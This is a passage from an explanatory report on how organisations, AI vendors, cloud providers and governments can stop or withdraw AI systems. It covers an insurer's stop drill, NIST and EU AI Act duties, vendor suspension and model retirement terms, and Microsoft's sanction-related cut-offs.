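Even a successful stop can cause harm. Suppose the claims tool sorts incoming letters as well as drafting replies, and another program assigns the sorted letters to staff. When the operator blocks the model, letters pile up unsorted, and an urgent one about a burst pipe waits behind complaints about premiums. The owner needs a list of what depends on the tool and a way to do the urgent work manually. Without them, the person on duty may reasonably worry that stopping the tool will do more harm than the fault.

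### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Two items in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) deal directly with the authority to stop a system. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication that are clear to everyone concerned. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, and for assigned and understood responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Superseding a system means replacing it, so Manage 2.4 covers providing a fallback as well as stopping the system.

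Govern 1.6, which NIST reproduces in a comparison with an international standard, adds an inventory of AI systems. An owner will struggle to stop a tool that nobody has listed. For generative AI, NIST's companion guidance also recommends a plan for telling the people affected when an organisation deactivates a system, according to the copy at myctrl.tools. At the insurer, that means telling the claims handlers that the button is gone.

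The framework leaves the details to the organisation. NIST suggests actions for each item. For Manage 2.4, these cover protocols and metrics for deciding when to bypass or deactivate a system, according to the summary in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* says the suggestions are voluntary and not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change.

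The EU AI Act is binding, and it divides duties between supplier and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers what the supplier of a high-risk system must provide. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or its equivalent. A system that acts in several steps can halt in an unsafe state, as the claims tool would if it stopped after approving a payment but before recording it.

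The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, an organisation using a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who cannot log in to the system would be a doubtful choice. The deployer must also suspend and report a system that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, even when it is following the supplier's instructions.

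Financial institutions satisfy the duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so an insurer would be unwise to read it as permission to keep a risky system running.

None of these stop duties applies yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, suppliers and deployers have until August 2030. The insurer would first have to establish whether its tool is high-risk, and a tool that only drafts letters may well not be.

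Some duties on deployers do apply now:

| Duty on deployers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses of AI | In force since February 2025; on 2 December 2026 the EU added a ban on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| Support staff in learning about AI | In force, in a softer form since the July amendment |
| Tell people about deepfakes, certain AI-written publications, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | In force since 2 August 2026 |
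| Assign trained overseers with authority | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Suspend a risky high-risk system and report it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists the disclosure duties. Of the duties now in force, only the prohibitions can require a deployer to stop using a system, and few insurers would consider the prohibited uses. Other laws or the insurer's own contracts may still require it to stop.

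### How many organisations know their time to stop

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, governance and security workers, asked more than 3,400 professionals in its 2026 poll how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) reports that 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer.

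The European results look similar. ISACA (2026) found that 59% did not know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour. These answers come from the same survey as the earlier ones, so they are not independent confirmation.

In the full results, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026). The poll measures only what respondents know, and an auditor may be unaware of a sound procedure in the engineering department. But respondents' jobs involve checking such procedures, so if they have not heard of one, the staff on the night shift may not have either.

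There is more reason to doubt the 32% than the 56%. Respondents can easily estimate that a stop would take under an hour without ever having timed one, and the published figures do not show how many had.

### A drill that measures time to stop

Goryachev advises readers to measure, in a real test, how many minutes pass between an alert and a stopped agent, and to bring that number to their executive team's next discussion of AI risk. The insurer can do this in an evening by sending the person on duty a harmless test alert outside office hours and letting the procedure run. The owner should know that a drill will happen that month, but not when.

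Before the drill, someone sets up marked test requests that go once a minute through every known route: the claims tool, the direct account, the cloud marketplace and the office software. Each queue also gets a marked test letter addressed to the insurer. The stop is complete when none of these requests or letters gets through any more, whatever the operator's screen shows. An observer writes down when the operator answered, when someone gave the order and when the operator pulled each lever.

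The first drill might go like this:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The test alert goes out | – |
| 21:14 | The operator answers | 14 |
| 21:31 | The deputy orders a stop | 17 |
| 21:36 | The operator blocks the gateway and revokes the tool's access to the claims system | 5 |
| 22:20 | A last test letter leaves an overnight queue, and the operator cancels the rest | 44 |

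The insurer's time to stop is 80 minutes, though anyone watching the claims tool would have reported 36 minutes. A faster gateway would save almost no time. The insurer would save more by listing its queues and letting the operator act without waiting for the deputy.

The drill should also cover the restart, including who approves it and whether old jobs run when access returns. Somebody then has to remove the test material. After Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one trading desk kept using the test data on Monday morning. The SEC found that the mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made narrow fixes to the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

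The insurer should repeat the drill whenever it adds a route, changes supplier or gives the tool a new permission. It should record the date and result of each drill beside the owner's name in its inventory of AI systems.

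## What the model vendor can withdraw, and on what terms

A vendor can suspend one customer's account or retire a model for everyone. The contract governs suspension, but the vendor usually sets the notice period for retirement on a separate web page, which it can edit. A vendor can also make a model slower, more expensive or more restricted without formally withdrawing it.

### Reading a vendor's terms

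A reader checking when a vendor can stop an AI system can skip most of the contract. The relevant clauses usually have headings such as suspension, termination, modification, fees and limits on liability. For each clause, the reader needs to know what conditions allow the vendor to act, who decides whether they have been met, how much notice the customer gets and what the customer can claim afterwards.

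Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the version online in late November 2026, allow it to suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk, that the customer or any of its users is breaking the rules, that the law forbids the service, or that providing it would cost materially more. Anthropic may also suspend a customer if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts it off. An insurer that follows every rule could therefore still lose access because Anthropic's costs rose. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice but sets no minimum notice period, and it accepts no liability for what a suspension costs the customer.

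The contract also incorporates a usage policy, a list of supported regions and terms for particular services. These documents contain some of the rules that can lead to a suspension. Anthropic can change the terms with 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes, so the insurer has to reread them from time to time.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave it narrower grounds for suspension, which did not include higher costs. OpenAI replaced that version on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured quotations in August 2026 that match several of the older clauses, but a buyer should check the current suspension clause. A buyer should also check Google's current terms. Google (2021) reserved the right to suspend access to its APIs without notice, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) added rules for its Gemini models. Google also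 said in a summary of changes to its API terms that it may end a customer's use for any reason.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, breach by customer or user, legal bar, materially higher cost, loss of a supplier | Legal requirement, breach, security emergency | Reasonable belief that the customer is breaking the terms |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, no minimum | Reasonable efforts, or none where necessary | None required |
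| Ending the contract | Any reason with 30 days' notice; at once if the law forbids the service | Breach uncorrected after 30 days, or insolvency | Any reason |
| Minimum notice of retirement | 60 days for publicly released models | 6 months; 3 months for specialised and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | An earliest shutdown date for each model |
| Country and ownership | Supported regions only; no majority owner from an unsupported region | Customer must obey sanctions and export controls | Available regions only |
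| Identity checks | Customer must help verify its identity and use | Accurate account details; approval for some cybersecurity models | Users must be at least 18 |
| Changes to the service | Supplied "as available" | OpenAI may update it; customer may leave if it loses material functions | Google may limit the rate of requests |
| Remedies | None for suspension; otherwise up to 12 months' fees, through arbitration | Up to 12 months' payments, with exceptions, through arbitration | No liability for losses that were not reasonably foreseeable |

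The right to leave OpenAI gives the insurer limited protection. OpenAI emails notice of a material reduction to the account's address, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. If that address belongs to an engineer who is away for two weeks, the insurer can lose the right before anyone reads the message. Leaving does not restore the missing function, and the insurer may still owe the rest of any minimum spending it agreed to.

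The remedies are small too. If the insurer had paid Anthropic $40,000 over the past year, it could recover at most $40,000 for a breach, and the contract excludes lost profits and the cost of a substitute. Before arbitration, the two sides must spend up to 45 days trying to settle informally. Either side may ask for an urgent order to restore the service, but seeking one is expensive and may not get the claims tool working within days.

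### Suspected misuse

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts over an unspecified violation of its usage policy, Tom's Hardware reported. Molina, a representative of the company, complained on X that it had received no explanation and could appeal only by filling in a Google form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation for the cutoff was a false alarm by an automated system.

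Vendors have good reason to act before they have proof, since someone using a model to plan a cyberattack could finish while an investigator was still reading the logs. They also have reason to withhold details that might help the next abuser avoid detection. Neither reason really justifies stopping 60 people's work over a suspicion that might concern one of them. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, OpenAI could first ask the customer to suspend the employee concerned, and do so itself only if the customer was slow. But the agreement also allowed OpenAI to suspend the whole customer for a breach, so an insurer could not count on losing only one employee's access.

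Molina concluded that you should never rely on a single vendor. The insurer's named owner could take an easier precaution by finding the vendor's appeal form and a human contact there before needing either.

### Competitors and ownership

Windsurf, which makes an AI programming tool, lost nearly all its direct capacity for Anthropic's Claude 3.x models for a reason that had little to do with how it used them. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced the cut on 3 June 2025 and said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. On 5 June, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

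Mohan objected that Windsurf had been willing to pay for the full capacity. The company bought some from other providers and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. Windsurf had lost its main supplier over OpenAI's planned takeover, but that deal fell through in July. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead, and direct access to Claude soon returned.

Anthropic next revoked OpenAI's own access to the Claude API, Wired reported on 1 August 2025. Anthropic said it did so because OpenAI's technical staff had breached its terms by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the two companies disagreed mainly about where testing ends and product development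 begins.

All three vendors restrict the use of their services to develop competing models. Anthropic's ban also covers any "competing product or service", a category that grows each time Anthropic launches something new. A company that sells a programming tool is clearly at risk, as Cursor found when OpenAI planned to end its direct supply in 2026. An insurer drafting letters for its own customers faces little risk, but it might need legal advice if it began selling the claims tool to other insurers and its vendor had a similar product.

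In early September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve, such as China. A subsidiary in Singapore with a Chinese parent could lose access even if it had not moved or broken any usage rule. Anthropic argued that such companies may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services under their home country's laws, and could use its models to help develop rival ones. An executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

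Anthropic adopted this majority-ownership test as its own policy, without a government order. A vendor can check ownership more easily than intentions, though a customer can reasonably object that majority ownership is a crude measure of who controls a company and a poor guide to what its staff do with a model. An insurer can lose access because its shareholders change, so whoever negotiates a sale should check the AI suppliers' rules.

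### Retiring a model

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to free computing capacity for new releases, and promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Notice ranged from 62 to 189 days for retirements announced in 2025, but from 60 to 62 days for the four announced between January and mid-November 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped working on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in its version name.

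Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is short for an insurer that has to test a replacement, rewrite its instructions and get the result approved. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces customers who value it to switch, and that researchers lose the ability to compare models over time. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes eventually to make past models available again, but has set no date.

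OpenAI promises more notice, at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI's retirement page gives no reason for the shorter notice, which breaks the six-month promise unless OpenAI has an unpublished safety or compliance concern. On OpenAI's developer forum, customers objected to the short notice in one thread and asked OpenAI in another to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaved the same way.

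GPT-4o is the best-documented case because OpenAI removed it more than once. When GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT without notice, and existing conversations switched to the new model. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, by the software developer Willison (2025), records complaints from users, some of whom preferred the older model for creative work and "emotional nuance". It also relays the academic Casey Fiesler's point that, although OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, removing it suddenly could hurt people who already relied on it for advice.

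OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. By 12 August it was back for all of them, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" of any future removal. OpenAI later gave 15 days' notice that it was retiring the model. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more warmth and control over style, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI did not give the number of users behind that percentage, but 0.1% of Willison's figure of 700 million weekly ChatGPT users would be 700,000 people.

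The final removal happened on different dates for different routes:

| Route to GPT-4o | Announced | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| API, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) for business and education customers | Early 2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| API, dated versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

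OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates for chatgpt-4o-latest, and an OpenAI help page gives the extension for business customers. A company that used GPT-4o both in ChatGPT and in its own software had to plan for at least two endings, eleven months apart. Cloud customers have more dates to track, because Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement schedules. Anthropic advises these customers to look up the dates that apply to them instead of waiting for an email.

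An owner can automate some of the work of tracking model shutdowns. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, which a small program could check every morning. Anthropic offers a spreadsheet of usage by key and model, which would reveal a forgotten report still calling an old version. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a customer who can afford it can sometimes keep a model that others have lost.

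### Capabilities that most customers never receive

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to organisations it selected for Project Glasswing, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general sale. Most customers had no notice period or appeal because they never had access.

The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much it helped in practice with finding them. Selective release gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a comparable tool. An organisation outside the programme can fairly object that it faces the same attackers with weaker tools, and that a private company decided whose software was important enough to protect first.

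Vendors continued to sell models only to approved customers after the preview. endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site that tracks software lifetimes, lists Mythos 5 as available only to approved customers, with no published retirement date. Anthropic's 60-day minimum covers publicly released models, so those customers may have less protection than ordinary Claude users. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a similar scheme called Daybreak, which in August 2026 offered approved defenders two tiers of access. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which also required Daybreak set-up before the first request.

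An approved customer cannot be sure which model will replace a retired one. OpenAI plans to retire a preview of its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity model on 1 February 2027 and recommends replacing it with the "most capable cyber model available to you," which depends on what OpenAI has approved the customer to use. A security team that builds a process around such a model should therefore keep a fallback that needs no special approval.

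### Quieter withdrawals

A vendor can withdraw much of its service without closing the customer's account. Windsurf lost most of its capacity but kept its contract, and throttling could do the same to an insurer. Vendors have to ration chips when demand exceeds supply. Customers usually object to how the chips are shared out, because a vendor can favour its own products or its larger customers without announcing it.

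A price rise can also lead a customer to stop using a model, though more slowly than a suspension. Anthropic can raise its published rates 30 days after posting the change. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed it to do so after 14 days, and Google's 2024 terms normally gave 30. If the cost of each draft tripled, the insurer might decide to switch the tool off.

New safety filters can block requests that a model previously accepted. The stricter classifier on Fable 5, for example, blocked some debugging requests. Vendors also remove settings. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. An insurer that had kept the temperature low to keep its letters consistent would have to rely on written instructions instead, and test whether they worked.

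A vendor can also change the model behind an alias, a name that points to whichever version the vendor chooses. When OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new version on 24 June 2026, customers who used that name got a different model without changing anything. An alias saves customers the work of upgrading, which many probably want. A pinned version, which usually has a date in its name, is safer for a tool that someone has tested and approved.

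Dated model names also cause confusion when a vendor retires them. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had been notified that gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 would shut down on 10 December 2026 could not tell whether the undated name, gpt-5-mini, would keep working. OpenAI's retirement page lists both names but gives the date as 11 December. In *Deprecation notice*, another forum thread, a developer found that the list included an alias but not the dated version it pointed to.

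Requests to a retired Claude model fail, but software that uses some retired Google models may continue to work. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* summarises an announcement of 1 December 2026 that included automatic routing for Google's Argon and Gemini 2.5 models. An error stops the insurer's letters but makes the change obvious, whereas automatic routing keeps them going out, possibly from a model the insurer has never tested. The insurer can reduce that risk by recording the model name returned with each answer and alerting the owner when it changes, although the name may be an alias that stays the same when the model changes.

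### What limits the vendor

The standard contract restrains a vendor less than a customer might hope, for the reasons in the table, though a large customer can sometimes negotiate better terms. Published retirement policies are more generous, but a customer may not be able to enforce them. Anthropic's contract lists several other documents as part of the agreement, but not the retirement page. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would materially match their documentation. A customer might argue that this covers the six months' notice in the developer documentation, but even a successful claim would normally be worth no more than a year's payments.

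Competition law rarely helps a customer cut off by a single vendor. In the US and the EU, companies can generally choose their customers, and the exceptions mostly concern dominant firms. The EU's Court of Justice set a strict test in its 1998 *Bronner* judgment, which required, among other things, that the service be indispensable to the customer's business. Windsurf would have struggled to meet that test, since it could offer its users Gemini instead. A regulator might take more interest if several leading vendors cut off companies that make rival programming tools, because those companies would have fewer alternatives.

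Reputational pressure has sometimes changed a vendor's decision much faster than any legal claim could. OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within days in August 2025, after many ChatGPT users complained on Reddit. Business customers complained more quietly about losing GPT-4.1 in late 2026. By mid-November, the forum thread where they asked OpenAI to keep it had 177 views, and OpenAI had not changed the shutdown date. An insurer complaining alone would probably have about as much influence as those customers.

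## What the cloud provider can cut off

An insurer with little influence over its vendor might buy the same model through a large cloud company, hoping for some protection. Amazon resells outside vendors' models through Bedrock, Microsoft through Foundry on its Azure cloud, and Google through Google Cloud. The insurer could also rent chips and run an open-weight model itself. The vendor has far less power over a model that the insurer runs, but the cloud provider can cut the insurer off under either arrangement.

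### Who runs a resold model

On Bedrock, AWS staff operate the accounts that hold vendors' models. AWS keeps a separate account for each vendor's models in every region (a group of data centres in one area) where it offers Bedrock. The vendor delivers a model and AWS copies it into the account, which the vendor cannot access.

Claude in Foundry differs in that Anthropic operates the service, whether the customer chooses to run it on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft manages the endpoint, but Anthropic's commercial terms govern the handling of prompts and answers, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Anthropic is also the seller, although the charge appears on the customer's Azure bill. An insurer that chose Foundry to deal only with Microsoft would still depend on Anthropic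 for every draft.

A customer can't tell who runs a model from the name of the marketplace, since Microsoft itself has long run OpenAI's models on Azure. Google Cloud offers Claude as a managed service on Google's machines, which is closer to the Bedrock arrangement. Google is both vendor and cloud provider for its own Gemini models, so buying them there involves no second company.

| | Claude on Bedrock | Claude in Foundry | Open-weight model on rented chips |
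|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs inference | AWS | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines or its own | The customer |
| Who holds the weights | AWS has a copy; the customer has none | Anthropic; the customer has none | The customer |
| Whose terms apply | AWS's and Anthropic's | Microsoft's and Anthropic's | The cloud provider's, and the model's licence |
| Who can remove the model | AWS, alone or at Anthropic's request | Anthropic or Microsoft | The customer, though the provider can stop the machines |
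| Who can suspend the account | AWS | Microsoft, and Anthropic can refuse to serve it | The cloud provider |
| Who can close a region | AWS | Microsoft or Anthropic | The cloud provider |

A marketplace customer must comply with both the cloud provider's terms and the vendor's. AWS may use automated systems to look for breaches of either, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Cloud providers' standard terms also generally let them suspend an account over a security risk or an unpaid bill. This can cut off much more than a vendor's suspension would, because the same account may hold the claims tool, the customer records and the logs.

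The system's owner at the insurer can also block a model, but must do so in advance. AWS no longer makes customers switch on each Bedrock model before using it, so an administrator who wants to keep a model off has to block it in the account's access rules. For many models, a user also needs permission to subscribe through Amazon's marketplace. Once a user has subscribed to a model in one region, AWS lets that user request it in every other region that offers it. Blocking new subscriptions only in Frankfurt may therefore leave the model available in Ireland.

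### Running a model on rented chips

To run a model itself, the insurer downloads the weights, copies them to rented machines and installs the software that answers requests. No vendor can then retire the model, change it or put a new filter in front of it. The cloud provider can still stop the machines, but if the insurer keeps a second copy of the weights elsewhere, it can start again with another provider. A Bedrock customer whose account is closed by AWS has no copy of the weights to move.

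Starting again requires chips, which can be hard to find. CoreWeave's vice-president Ben Richardson told British MPs that the company, which rents out chips for AI, had $55 billion of unfulfilled orders in the third quarter of 2025 (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). An insurer that uses AI only to draft letters needs very few chips by CoreWeave's standards and could probably get them if it paid enough. The cheapest rentals, known as spot capacity, are riskier because the provider can take the machines back when it wants them for another customer, and AWS normally gives two minutes' warning.

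### When a cloud account adds a route

Suppose the insurer has a direct account with Anthropic and adds one on Bedrock. If Anthropic suspends the direct account over a false alarm, or Anthropic's own servers fail, the Bedrock account may well keep working. Windsurf got some of this protection in 2025 by buying Claude capacity from other providers after Anthropic cut its direct supply.

The second account does not help if the vendor withdraws the model itself. Bedrock customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else and had to wait for Anthropic to bring it back.

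Suppose, for illustration, that in any year there is a 2% chance that the vendor withdraws the model from everyone, a 1% chance that the insurer loses its direct account and a 1% chance that it loses its Bedrock account, all independent of each other. With either account alone, the insurer has about a 3% chance of losing the model. With both, the chance falls to just over 2%. The second account removes nearly all the risk of losing the model through an account problem, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the vendor withdraws the model.

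An insurer that replaces its direct account with a Bedrock account gains no such protection, because it still has only one route, which either AWS or Anthropic can now close. Adding a Foundry account to a direct account could help if Anthropic's own data centres failed, provided the insurer had chosen a model that runs on Microsoft's machines. But Anthropic operates the service behind both accounts and could refuse the insurer on both.

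### Three Microsoft cases

The best-known cloud cut-offs of 2025 all involved Microsoft and affected email and storage more than AI models, but they show what a provider can do to a customer and on whose behalf.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. In late September it disabled only specified subscriptions, cutting the unit off from some storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

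Smith said that investigators had relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records showed that the customer used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This limit is sensible, but it means a provider may know how much a customer stores without knowing what it is. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get.

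The seven weeks also gave the unit time to move its data. It appears to have moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article in the Irish Examiner. Unnamed intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian. If those sources are right, the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft. Lawfare concluded more broadly that companies as well as governments may have "kill switches", and may use them against a state's own programmes.

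Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, had much less warning. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025 because of its Russian owners, who include the oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, in Outlook Business, cites Reuters' sources as saying this happened on a Tuesday, apparently 22 July. *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, in the Free Press Journal, dates it to Monday 28 July. The earlier date fits better, because the Delhi High Court was already dealing with Nayara's petition on the 28th.

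Nayara's staff lost their email and the company lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences. Staff switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, to keep in touch. Microsoft restored the services before a hearing on 30 July, so Nayara was probably without them for about a week. *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that the judge let the company withdraw its petition and return if it had further trouble. The court therefore never decided whether an American company could apply European sanctions to an Indian customer in India.

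It is unclear why Microsoft restored the service. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was also talking to the EU about keeping Nayara's service running. An insurer in Nayara's position could sue too, but it shouldn't count on a hearing within days.

The third case is still disputed. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. On 15 May, Quell reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to court staff, and that Khan had moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail. Microsoft did not respond to Quell's request for comment.

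Microsoft has since given several accounts. Smith said the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court, but would not discuss how Khan lost access, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In February 2026 another executive, Hugh Milward, told the Business and Trade Committee that the ICC had made the decision. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. Microsoft still maintained that it had been in contact with the court throughout and that the court decided which of its users had access.

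Either Microsoft or the court's own administrators could have disabled Khan's account, and the denials are consistent with either having done it. Smith's denial was about service to the whole court, while Quell's report was about Khan's mailbox. There is little doubt that Khan lost the account because of American sanctions, after discussions between Microsoft and the court, and that the court kept its other services.

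Microsoft may handle the next such case differently. Citing the magazine WirtschaftsWoche, heise online reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company only provides a technical platform and that customers must decide whether to give a sanctioned employee access. Microsoft would then not have to single out individuals, but the customer would take on the legal risk. This would do little for a customer that was itself the target of the sanctions, as Nayara was.

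### How states act through cloud providers

In the Nayara and ICC cases, governments imposed sanctions without intervening in any servers directly, and a company with worldwide operations had to decide what the sanctions required of it. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, had already proposed a more deliberate version of this, arguing that computing providers could act as intermediary regulators of AI, somewhat as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. A provider would secure its systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules. It could often estimate how much computing a customer used, and whether the customer was training a model or running one, without reading any data.

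At the time, the US was preparing record-keeping rules for providers under an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The main obstacle to going further through export controls was a 2009 legal opinion by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that nobody could ship to China without a licence. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

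A new US rule narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, even to chips inside foreign-made equipment.

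The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total can include several data centres if a network links them to work as one. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest.

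This matters to small customers if the total covers all such customers together, as Morrison Foerster's description seems to imply. A Chinese-owned insurer using eight chips would be far below the threshold alone, but its provider might exceed it because another customer is an AI laboratory. The provider could then apply for a licence or drop some customers, and the insurer would have little say in that decision.

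Chips that a data centre already has are a harder case. Guidance that BIS (2026) issued on 31 May did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using them. Under the November rule, a data centre that was already providing significant computing power to the listed companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to any operator that plans to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about the legality of past arrangements contestable, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

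The rule makes providers do much of the verification and enforcement that Heim and colleagues described. To comply, a provider has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and add up what they use. An insurer without such a parent should have little more to do than fill in an extra form, but one that sells a majority stake to a Chinese group may have to explain its new ownership to its cloud provider as well as to Anthropic.

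### What a sovereign cloud can promise

A sovereign cloud is a service that a provider promises to keep under local control, usually with local data centres and staff and sometimes through a separate local company. AWS, for example, runs a European Sovereign Cloud based in Germany. Its documentation covers Bedrock there, with a warning that features may vary by region.

Milward described several protections to the British MPs. Microsoft's Azure Local can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to the company. Microsoft promises in contracts to support its government customers and is willing to defend them in American courts. It has also set up a governance structure in the EU and might extend it to the UK. Customers can encrypt their data themselves for extra security.

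If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop serving a European ministry, encryption would keep the ministry's data private but would not keep the service running. Lawyers could contest the order, but Microsoft might have to obey it until a judge suspended it. A separate European board could object, but an American parent company would still face American penalties. Azure Local is the most useful of these protections because the equipment could keep working during the dispute, though Milward's description limits it to certain work and a period of time. The promise to go to court covers government customers, so the insurer could not assume that it was covered.

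Milward was calm mainly because technology is one of America's biggest exports, so a government that cut off allies would damage its own industry. The MP Charlie Maynard objected that Washington has more leverage over Microsoft than anyone else does. Milward answered that Microsoft would not have a business for long if it willingly dropped customers. Maynard replied that Khan had lost the account all the same and that "this could happen to us". The economic damage Milward described makes a general shutdown unlikely, but it is less of a deterrent to sanctions on one person or company, which cost American exporters very little.

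The hosting location also gives less protection when an order applies to the model itself. The June order barred every foreign national from Fable 5, wherever they were, so a sovereign cloud in Germany hosting it could have served almost nobody.

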